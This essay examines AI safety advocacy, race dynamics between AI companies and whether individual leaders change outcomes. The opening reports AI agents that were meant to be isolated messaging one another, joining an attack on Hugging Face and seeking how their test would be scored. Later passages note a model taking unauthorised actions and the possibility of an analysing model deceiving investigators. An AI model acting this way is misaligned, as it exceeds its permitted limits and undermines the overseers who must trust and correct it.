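The investigators couldn't run the research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. The three investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of it, although other copies of the same model had joined the attack. They warned that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and that they couldn't rule out deliberate deception.

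OpenAI could remove any non-public information before publication. In return, the investigators could describe the terms of their work and state at the top whether anything important was missing. They wrote that nothing important to their conclusions was missing, except where they had marked it. Readers who trust the investigators therefore don't have to guess whether the company hid something crucial.

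The investigators found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents were mostly trying to find out how their test would be scored, and they recognized that their actions were out of bounds. OpenAI wrote in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the outside assessment had informed its own analysis. California's complaint against OpenAI also gives the figure of about 700, according to International Business Times UK, though the state may have got it from the company.

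Some readers of the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* thought the investigation didn't deserve to be called independent. One pointed out that OpenAI could edit the text and not invite critical investigators next time. That commenter wanted investigators to have powers closer to those of US plane crash investigators. Another replied that OpenAI had at least let the team come back for more data.

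The critics are right about the terms, which kept the investigators from asking how often such incidents happened. OpenAI doesn't seem to have used the terms to suppress embarrassing findings, but another company might. California's attorney general was able to ask about the number of incidents. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI reported more than 80 to his office, which was more than it had published or outside researchers had found. The state still accuses the company of stonewalling its investigation.

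Evaluators can also change minds with research that needs less permission. In November 2026 METR published a report on how much AI is speeding up AI research, and Mowshowitz writes in *AI #194* that many experts then moved their forecasts earlier. Paul Christiano now says there is a material risk of an AI takeover in the next 6 to 12 months. He sits on the OpenAI committee that can halt a release, so METR's measurements may have influenced someone with formal authority. Nobody has reported a decision that followed from them.

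### A bestseller, report cards and a leaked bill

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. In September 2025 they published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. They argue that companies grow AI systems through training rather than designing them, and so can't choose what goals the systems end up with. In their view, a system far more capable than people, with goals even slightly different from human goals, would have reasons to take resources that people need and would succeed. They believe no one would survive to learn from the mistake, so they want an international treaty to stop anyone from building such a system.

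Ben Bernanke, who has since become one of Anthropic's trustees, was one of the people who praised the book, calling it a compelling account of the risks. Campaigners can rarely know in advance which of their readers will gain that kind of power. But Bernanke's praise doesn't mean that he wants a treaty, and there is no public sign that the book has affected what he does as a trustee.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which gathers evidence on AI companies' safety and has a panel of outside experts grade them. In July 2025 Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and OpenAI got a C. No company got more than a D for its plans to keep control of AI as capable as people. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* quotes that month's studies by the institute and another nonprofit, SaferAI, as finding that leading companies showed a "striking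 lack of commitment to many areas of safety".

The grades depend partly on what companies say. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025), the evidence about Anthropic includes Dario Amodei's public warnings and the fact that four of the company's founders had signed a statement about extinction. Warnings are easier to give than safeguards are to build, so a grade based on them may overrate a company whose leaders speak well. OpenAI's overall grade had risen from the D+ it received the previous December, but the institute had also changed its criteria. No company has publicly credited the grades with a change in its safety policy.

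Critics had a more visible effect on a bill that Anthropic drafted for Congress in autumn 2026. After the text leaked, they objected that it would override too much state law. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, soon replied that Anthropic would revise the wording to make it clearer that states could still set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz thought this was better than nothing but still unacceptable. He describes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* how Amodei also replied at length to Nathan Calvin, a campaigner who had listed ways he thought the company had let people down.

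The critics probably succeeded because they objected to particular clauses in a text that was easy to change. Anthropic also cares about its reputation among people who worry about AI. In 2025 OpenAI, by contrast, had subpoenaed several nonprofits that opposed its restructuring, saying it wanted to know whether Elon Musk was behind them. The subpoenas suggest OpenAI considered these nonprofits worth worrying about, but answering a subpoena is expensive for a small organisation.

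### Four joint statements

One scientist's warning is easy to dismiss as eccentric, so campaigners have also collected signatures. The table compares four of their statements.

| Date | Organiser | Signers | Demand | Traceable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and hundreds of others | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | The president of the European Commission quoted it in a major speech |
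| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Over 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates | Prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe, and strong public support | A US congressman endorsed it |
| March 2026 | A coalition that Tegmark helped to organise | About 40 organisations, including trade unions and religious groups | Keep humans in charge of AI | Three of the organisations later sued five AI companies together |
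| November 2026 | Center for AI Safety | Over 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates | Reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power" | None so far |

The first statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, was the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The center explains on the statement's page that it wanted to make the worst risks easier to talk about and to show how many experts took them seriously. It succeeded by that standard. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read the sentence out in her annual speech to the European Parliament and called for an international scientific panel on AI.

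It's harder to tell whether the statement helped bring about the Bletchley Park summit. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister who hosted it, had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic six days before the statement came out, so he might have held the summit anyway.

Chief executives could sign the one-sentence 2023 statement because it didn't ask them to do anything in particular, but the October 2025 statement called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost everything. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes the signers as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. They ranged from Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, to Meghan, Duchess of Sussex. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman, endorsed the statement, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*, but no country has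 passed such a ban. The Future of Life Institute had already called for a six-month pause in an open letter in March 2023, and it admits in *Anthropic warns of AI self-improvement risks, considers a pause* (2026) that nobody heeded the letter.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is endorsed by organisations, including the AFL-CIO's technology institute, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America. Such organisations have members, staff and sometimes lawyers, who can keep working on an issue after press coverage fades. On 12 November 2026 three of the endorsers, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, joined a fourth group in suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over the danger of losing control of AI, though they might have sued together without the declaration.

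The plaintiffs quote leading figures at all five companies who have acknowledged severe threats from AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. Public warnings by executives can thus help people hold them to their words years later.

Such a broad coalition also has a drawback, because its members want different things. In 2025 Ball and another policy analyst, Anton Leicht, advised AI safety advocates to leave their allies and make a deal with Congress, accepting that it would override many state laws in exchange for federal rules for frontier AI. Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, replied that voters were on the advocates' side and that nobody would work with them again if they betrayed their partners. The declaration's list of endorsers suggests that many advocates took Hashim's side.

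The statement of November 2026, published the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, accused the company of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. Signers included Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI development to go faster, and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) reports that Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, argued that a company can't convincingly call itself safe while weakening its earlier commitments. Tegmark urged investors to think twice before risking "the lives of their loved ones", according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026).

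Investors went ahead with the largest stock market listing in history. Twelve days after the statement, Amodei delayed Anthropic's next training run. The timing suggests the statement may have influenced him, but he had published an essay about pacing AI development well before it appeared, and he has not credited his critics for the delay.

### Did the warnings change public opinion?

Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who said they were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. Hinton's resignation and the first two open letters fell between those polls, but so did the spread of ChatGPT, which let millions of people form their own opinions. The warnings continued over the next two years, but the figure hardly changed and was 50% in June 2025.

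In an exit poll at the November 2026 midterm elections, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Pew asked a different question, so the two results don't show how far opinion moved. NDTV Profit attributes the growing concern that year to anger about data centres and a series of hacks involving AI.

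In another poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* acknowledges that more people named corruption or the cost of living, and that it's hard to tell how many were thinking about catastrophic risks. Voters restricted or rejected data centres in 44 of the 45 ballots with complete counts, after local campaigns mostly about noise, electricity bills and the environment. Scientists and campaigners may have helped people see the hacks as a warning about something worse, but no poll has tested that.

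### What critics say about the famous names

One main complaint about these warnings is that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI already harms. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, makes this argument in Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), pointing out that armies already use AI systems to kill people. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks Anthropic's safety policies have always put too little emphasis on everyday errors and other current harms, according to the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*.

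Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this complaint in experiments with more than 10,000 people. Reading headlines about existential risk made participants more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which concerned them more than existential risk throughout. The experiments are good evidence about readers, but weaker evidence about legislators, who have limited time, or journalists, who might interview Hinton instead of someone who lost a job or a benefit because of a faulty system.

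People within the field have made similar criticisms. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts for the research nonprofit FAR.AI between March 2023 and February 2024. Eight thought the movement was too insular, and two of them said it had been too quick to dismiss people who work on AI ethics issues such as racism in AI systems. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, argued that the two groups want many of the same things, including independent audits and tests before release. Some campaigners seem to have acted on these criticisms since then, as unions and child-safety groups were behind the 2026 declaration.

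Nine interviewees thought the field had relied too much on long theoretical arguments, especially those of Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Four said that too many people adopted the opinions of a few leaders instead of thinking for themselves. If so, a list of a thousand signatures may represent fewer than a thousand independent judgements. Four interviewees thought some campaigners sounded too extreme, but another, the AI researcher David Krueger, thought the movement was too timid about saying plainly that AI might take over. McLean warns that the sample wasn't representative and that nobody from MIRI was available to answer the criticism.

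The other main complaint is that warnings advertise the technology. If a company says its product could end the world, investors may conclude that it is extremely powerful. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI also seemed to be using their warnings to win public favour and set the terms of their own oversight shortly before selling shares. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for years, and OpenAI said it had recently paused training its most advanced models.

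Outsiders have less to sell than AI companies do. Hinton gave up a job to speak freely, and Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop the whole industry from building what it is trying to build. But people can promote a technology without meaning to. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested many people in artificial general intelligence, helped DeepMind get funding, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing him, though the founders of all three leading companies did take ideas about AI risk seriously from the start. Five of the people McLean interviewed thought the existence of these companies was probably a bad thing. One of them, Daniel Filan, said you might suspect that something had gone wrong if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies.

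Close ties to the companies may also keep critics quiet. The Center for AI Safety claims that researchers hesitate to criticise Anthropic because the company's leaders built most of the AI safety field and are "roughly its sole funder". The funding claim is wrong for now, since Coefficient Giving still provides more than half of the private money. But some researchers may well hope for a job at Anthropic or a grant from its founders.

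Campaigners also risk their credibility when they give dates. Several well-known forecasters now think AI could start improving itself without human help in 2027, and Mowshowitz expects opponents to dismiss every warning about AI if that doesn't happen. He replies that people who give honest probabilities will often find that things come later than their best guess, and should lose only a little credibility when they do. Statisticians would agree, but voters and legislators may judge a missed date more harshly.

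## Would things have gone the same way without these people?

Campaigners who press a chief executive to slow down assume that the chief executive's choice matters. If a rival would take the lead and build the same thing a few weeks later, the chief executive can't give them what they want, even if persuaded. The same doubt applies to most people who make decisions about AI, and there are two very different answers to it.

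### Competition or choice

The argument that competition shapes events more than individuals do starts with money. Only a company that can raise tens of billions of dollars can train frontier models, and investors and suppliers provide that much because they expect a return. A company that keeps holding back its products will eventually lose customers, chips and researchers to one that doesn't. As a result, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), none of the companies wants to slow down first, even if they all agree that a slowdown would make AI safer. In 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework saying it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

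Cautious companies fall behind the frontier, so the people still running frontier companies are the ones who were willing to keep pace. This can happen without anyone being reckless. If they were all replaced, their successors would face the same bills and the same rivals.

One reason to think individual choices mattered is that so few people made the early ones. In the mid-2010s, perhaps a few dozen people were deciding how to build general AI, who should own it and what to promise the public. Others then copied their decisions. For example, a few evaluators and company staff worked out capability thresholds in 2023, and two years later California required every large developer to publish its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds of disaster, because he thinks the odds depend on how carefully people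 build it.

He also argues that competition can spread good practices, which he calls a "race to the top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic also encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence, which is a bad bargain if the safety practices at the top are still inadequate.

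Both sides could be right, since competition might determine roughly when a technology arrives while individuals determine who controls it and what precautions come with it.

### A race in which caution loses

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) puts the argument about competition into a small mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, *c*, is drawn at random, with every value between 0 and a maximum, μ, equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

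A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who succeeds, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are five teams, μ is 2, *e* is 1, and nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If all five take complete precautions, each has a 20% chance of winning. Now one team considers lowering its safety level from 1 to 0.99:

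- Its chance of winning rises by 0.01/μ = 0.005. Winning is worth 1 more to it than losing to a safe rival, so it gains 0.005.
- In the 20% of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra 1% risk of disaster, which costs it 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002.

The cut benefits the team overall, so the team makes it. The other four reason the same way, and all five keep cutting until *s* reaches 0.4. At that point, a team that cut a further 0.01 would gain only 0.005 × 0.4 = 0.002 and lose the same amount, so they stop. This is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. The winner then causes a disaster 60% of the time, although no team wanted one.

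With *n* teams, the expected gain from cutting safety equals the expected loss when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. More teams mean less safety because each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by taking risks. With two teams in the example, the expected loss from a cut rises to 0.005, which equals the gain, and both teams stay completely safe.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know more. The table applies their formulas to the same example, with μ = 2.

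| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor each other's. A team that knows it is weak will skimp on safety, because otherwise it will almost certainly lose. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but its lead limits how safe it can be. If it leads the runner-up by 0.3 and *e* is 1, its safety level is 0.3. Close races are therefore the most dangerous. Adding teams can slightly reduce the risk, though, when skill matters far more than shortcuts and teams know only their own capability, because the winner is then more likely to be strong enough not to skimp on safety.

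Suppose, in the same example, that the head of one of the five teams insists on complete safety while the others stay at 0.4, with enmity at 1 and nobody knowing anyone's capability. That team's chance of winning drops from 20% to about 3%, and the risk of disaster falls only from 60% to 58%. If all five teams instead halved their enmity, the risk would fall to 20%. In this model, someone who improves relations between rivals can do far more good than someone who holds back a single team.

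### Where the AI industry differs from the model

The race in the model has a single finishing line, but AI companies release new systems every few months and regularly overtake one another, so a company that delays a release loses some ground but can still compete. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and, by Amodei's account, probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months, but it was still at the frontier that autumn.

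Precautions don't always slow a company down either. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the model, one reader pointed out that developers need some kinds of safety for their systems to work in the real world. For instance, human feedback made chatbots safer and more popular. This objection is weakest for the worst risks, since customers may never notice that an AI system is slightly better at deceiving its testers.

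Another assumption is that each team's capability is independent of the others', but companies that are behind learn from the leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models are about six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if Chinese companies couldn't follow American work. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models, buy similar training data later at lower prices, and use published or stolen ideas. If American companies held every new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would go roughly six months without new models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change.

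Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *How to pace the US frontier*. Parrack (2026) adds in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. These arguments weaken the claim that anyone who slows down will be overtaken, but mainly when American companies slow down together. If Anthropic alone waits, a Chinese developer can still learn from OpenAI's latest model.

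The model also leaves out governments and binding agreements, which Armstrong and colleagues mention as ways out of the race. It assumes that every team knows how dangerous its shortcuts are, but industry leaders disagree widely about this. A leader who wrongly believes the danger is small will take more shortcuts than the formula predicts, so the personal judgement of whoever is in front matters more than it does in the model.

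### Leaders who died or changed jobs

To find out whether a leader made a difference, researchers can study what happens when one leaves for reasons unrelated to the organisation's performance. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken did this for countries in *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005). They compared economic growth in the years before and after the deaths of 57 national leaders who had died in office of natural causes or in accidents since the Second World War. Because the timing of such deaths doesn't usually depend on the economy, any unusual shift in growth afterwards is probably due to the change of leader.

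They found that a leader one standard deviation better than average (better than roughly five out of six) raised annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points. The effect was strong in autocracies, especially those without political parties or a legislature, but there was no clear effect in democracies.

Some AI companies are more like autocracies in this respect, since founders such as Zuckerberg and Musk hold enough votes to overrule everyone else. The comparison suggests that the chief executive has a larger personal effect at Meta than at a company with a strong board. But Jones and Olken measured economic growth, so their results aren't direct evidence about safety. Competition may also restrict a chief executive more than a dictator, because an AI company could lose most of its customers to a rival in six months, while a country can't lose most of its citizens to a neighbour that quickly.

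In *Managing with Style* (2003), Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar followed about 500 top managers who had worked for at least two large American firms. If a manager borrowed heavily or bought many companies at one firm and then did the same at the next, the habit probably came from the manager. After allowing for differences between firms, knowing who the managers were explained on average about four percentage points more of the variation in firms' decisions and results. The figure was higher for some decisions, including how many companies to buy.

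This is a modest effect, and part of it may not be due to the managers, because a board that has decided to expand will look for someone who likes expanding. In *Managers with and without Style* (2013), Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce found that a company's policies changed no more than usual after a chief executive died, fell ill or retired at a normal age, but changed a lot after the board pushed one out. This is probably the best evidence from business for the case for competition, though it comes mostly from established firms with professional managers. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the plan themselves and chose the first directors, rather than being hired to carry out a board's plan.

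For researchers, the closest evidence comes from medicine and biology. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin compared the fields of 452 eminent scientists who died early with similar fields whose leading scientists were still alive. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field, while other scientists published about 8% more. These other scientists drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to write highly cited papers. *Superstar Extinction* (2010), by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang, found that after the deaths of 112 eminent scientists, their co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by a lasting 5 to 8%.

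So the work continues without the star, but in another direction. AI safety research is small enough for the same thing to happen, especially if it follows a few leaders as closely as some of McLean's interviewees thought. The finding applies less well to the companies, because someone with a new idea about frontier training needs a very large number of chips, while an outsider can enter a field of biology with a grant and a laboratory.

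### From DeepMind to OpenAI to Anthropic

The three companies that have done most to set the pace of AI share a history. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Elon Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, disliked the idea of Google controlling such a powerful technology. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to him that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Musk, Altman and several others announced OpenAI that December.

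Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) credits him with pioneering the GPT-3 project, which later led to ChatGPT. At the end of 2020 he and several colleagues left, partly because they doubted that OpenAI's leaders would take safety seriously enough, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic. Musk then started xAI in 2023 after years of criticising OpenAI, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, the year he left OpenAI.

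Each group of founders worried about somebody else's AI and responded by building its own, which adds a team in the race model. With the numbers used above, and if no team knows any team's capability, going from two teams to three raises the risk of disaster from zero to 33%, even if the third team has the best intentions.

There is good evidence that the new companies sped up AI development. Google had a capable chatbot called LaMDA in 2021 but kept it from the public. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google rushed out a competitor within four months and merged its two main AI research groups soon afterwards. Anthropic had also trained an early version of Claude before ChatGPT appeared, but chose not to release it, partly to avoid setting off a race. That decision delayed the race by a few months at most, because OpenAI went ahead and released ChatGPT.

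It is harder to say how much OpenAI's founders sped things up. Researchers at Google had published the transformer, the design behind all these models, in 2017. That same year, Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu showed that models improve predictably with more data and larger size, more than two years before OpenAI published its better-known version of the finding. Chips were getting cheaper regardless. Somebody else would probably have built something like GPT-3 and released it to the public within a few years. OpenAI's founders may have brought that forward by one or two years. This is a guess, but five years would be hard to believe.

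The companies also made AI safer in some ways. OpenAI and DeepMind researchers jointly developed training from human feedback, and other companies copied Anthropic's safety framework. Without rivals, Google might have had no reason to publish such a framework, and it had already told outsiders little about DeepMind's ethics board. But it would also have had less reason to hurry, and researchers would have had more time to learn how to control a weaker generation of models.

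There is stronger evidence that the chain sped up AI development than that it made AI safer. Google visibly changed its plans in response to ChatGPT. The safety benefit depends on whether companies keep careful practices when doing so hurts their business, and Anthropic gave up the best-known of these practices in February 2026.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic promised in earlier versions of its safety framework to stop making its models more powerful, or stop releasing them, if they approached certain dangerous capabilities before it had adequate safeguards. The people who designed such promises also hoped that a company would hurry to build safeguards if it knew it would otherwise have to stop.

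The new version dropped the promise. Attack of the Fanboy reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made no sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic now says it will at least match its competitors' safety efforts and publish more about its models' risks. It will delay development if it believes that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the policy sets no conditions Anthropic must meet before releasing a model, and that the company can change its mind again.

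The new condition is close to what the race model would predict. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows, and a team in a close race cannot be cautious without falling behind.

Anthropic's decision to drop its 2023 promise is strong evidence for the power of competition. Amodei and Kaplan were in charge both when the company made the promise and when it dropped it, but their rivals had become stronger in the meantime. OpenAI, under a very different chief executive, had already written a similar exception into its own framework.

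A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, describes the reasoning that seems to lie behind Anthropic's position. Suppose a company thinks AI has about an 80% chance of turning out well if it builds AI quickly, and only 60% if somebody else does. Stopping alone would then lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points. The logic is sound, but any company can apply it to itself. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each believe they are 20 points safer than the others, all three will keep going, and at least two of them will be wrong.

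Even after the promise ended, Anthropic stopped some training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). It did so after reporting two incidents in late July 2026, in one of which its model Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that some of Anthropic's riskier training environments were still paused at the start of September. OpenAI had committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

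Two companies with different leaders thus reacted to similar accidents in much the same way. A third chief executive would probably have paused too, because keeping the same agents running would have been hard to justify to regulators, customers or staff.

### Six weeks in the race

The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November is a better test of personal influence because he says no incident prompted it. Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining, the initial training run, from November to January, partly to protect its models' weights from theft. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the delay could be extended and that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow. Amodei calls the measures experiments rather than permanent commitments.

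Amodei considers six weeks very substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training begins. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post also wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks refining the result anyway. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% that morning, but an index provider was adding the company to its indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy.

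Tech Trenches also points out that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its 26 October prospectus, where a false statement could have legal consequences. So the delay is probably real. The critics' statement of 18 November came too late to have caused the decision, though it may have affected how Amodei presented it.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that models how quickly AI will improve once it does much of AI research itself. In the model, progress depends broadly on computing power and better software. Better software comes from experiments, which use computing power, and from the ideas and labour of researchers. More and more of these researchers are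 AI systems, so better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. To estimate the effect of a change, the group alters one input, such as the date of a training run, and looks at how much later AI reaches a given level of capability.

Six weeks is 42 days, so about 95% of the delay disappears. This seems to be mainly because Anthropic postpones one training run while its research continues. Its staff and agents can keep running experiments and improving existing models, and the new run can use what they have learned when it starts in January. The other measures in the table slow the research itself.

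| Measure | Median delay in the AI Futures model |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated; about 4 weeks until nearly all office work is |
| Waiting 60–90 days instead | About 2 months; 3.5–5 months |
| Limiting research on more capable AI to 15% of computing power from January 2027 | About a year until an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself very rapidly |

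Anthropic is also trying the 14-day wait, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The estimate for the 15% limit comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). Gould and Bostock ran the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. A wait has more effect than a single delay because it slows the feedback loop each time a new model arrives. Research still continues, since staff can use the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

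These are medians of wide ranges. Lifland thinks the figure of two to three days is slightly too low, and he generously assumes that the 60–90-day wait would apply to every small improvement in a model. The results also depend on the group's view of how strongly AI speeds up its own development, and the group expects events to move fast. Mowshowitz disagrees with the group in *Quickly, There's No Time*, where he puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research in 2027 at under 50%.

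A more basic difficulty is that the figure is for a delay to dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic isn't the only company at the frontier. If OpenAI reaches those capabilities first, postponing Anthropic's run won't delay their first appearance by even two days, so the figure could be too high as well as too low.

The estimate also leaves out several things Amodei might have hoped for. It doesn't measure what Anthropic does with the extra weeks, which could matter far more than a few days' delay if Anthropic uses them to prevent a foreign government from stealing the weights. It doesn't include any effect on legislation or the possibility that competitors imitate Anthropic, either.

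There is some precedent for one AI company imitating another. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company. Altman, Musk and Hassabis all expressed support for his proposal, and Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Trump, however, rejected a slowdown, saying that whoever wins AI wins. The commitment OpenAI copied was easy to make and fairly easy to weaken, and Mowshowitz has since found that the companies are giving evaluators less access than they promised.

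A training delay is much more expensive to copy, and it is too early to know whether anyone will. Even if OpenAI and Google each delayed a run by six weeks, the direct effect might be to slow capabilities by only days. Copying the delay would matter more if it led the companies to accept recurring delays, or Congress to require them.

Amodei probably made a difference here, though so far it looks small. The founders' majority protects him from other shareholders, and many chief executives would not have delayed a run unless they could point to an accident.

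### Nvidia without Jensen Huang

Cases like these are hard to judge because the person stays in the job, and nobody sees what a replacement would have done. A comparison is now possible at Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train frontier models. On 12 November 2026, the company announced that Jensen Huang, who co-founded it and had led it for 33 years, had resigned with immediate effect as president, chief executive and director. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer since 2013, became interim chief executive, and the board began looking for a permanent one. It said it expected operations, customer commitments and the product roadmap to continue without interruption.

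Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately* that Nvidia had lost about $600 billion in market value, roughly a seventh of its worth, in the days before the resignation, and that its shares fell by as much as another 10% on the news. Huang had no obvious successor. Taken literally, the fall suggests that investors considered him one of the most valuable employees in history, but they were also reacting to sudden uncertainty about who would run the company. Share prices are forecasts of profit, so they can't show whether AI will be safer or more dangerous without him.

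There is no clear sign yet that Huang's resignation has changed the supply of chips or government policy on them, which isn't surprising after three weeks. Nvidia and its manufacturers settle designs and production well in advance, so the chips that reach data centres in 2027 will mostly be ones Huang approved before he left. The quarterly results due on 17 November cover a period when he was still in charge. If shipments and new designs stay on schedule through 2028, the board will have been right that the company could do without him, at least in making chips.

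Huang's influence on policy may be harder to replace. He had personal access to Trump, and he publicly rebuked Amodei in 2025 for supporting controls on selling advanced chips to China. Kress may hold the same opinions, since Nvidia still has the same interest in selling chips, but Trump liked hearing from Huang and won't necessarily take her calls. If Washington tightens the controls in 2027, Huang's departure may not be the reason, because Democrats take over Congress in January and might have tightened them anyway. It would be stronger evidence that his departure mattered if Nvidia stopped fighting the controls, since its commercial reasons for opposing them haven't changed.

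## How can one judge who is well placed to affect outcomes?

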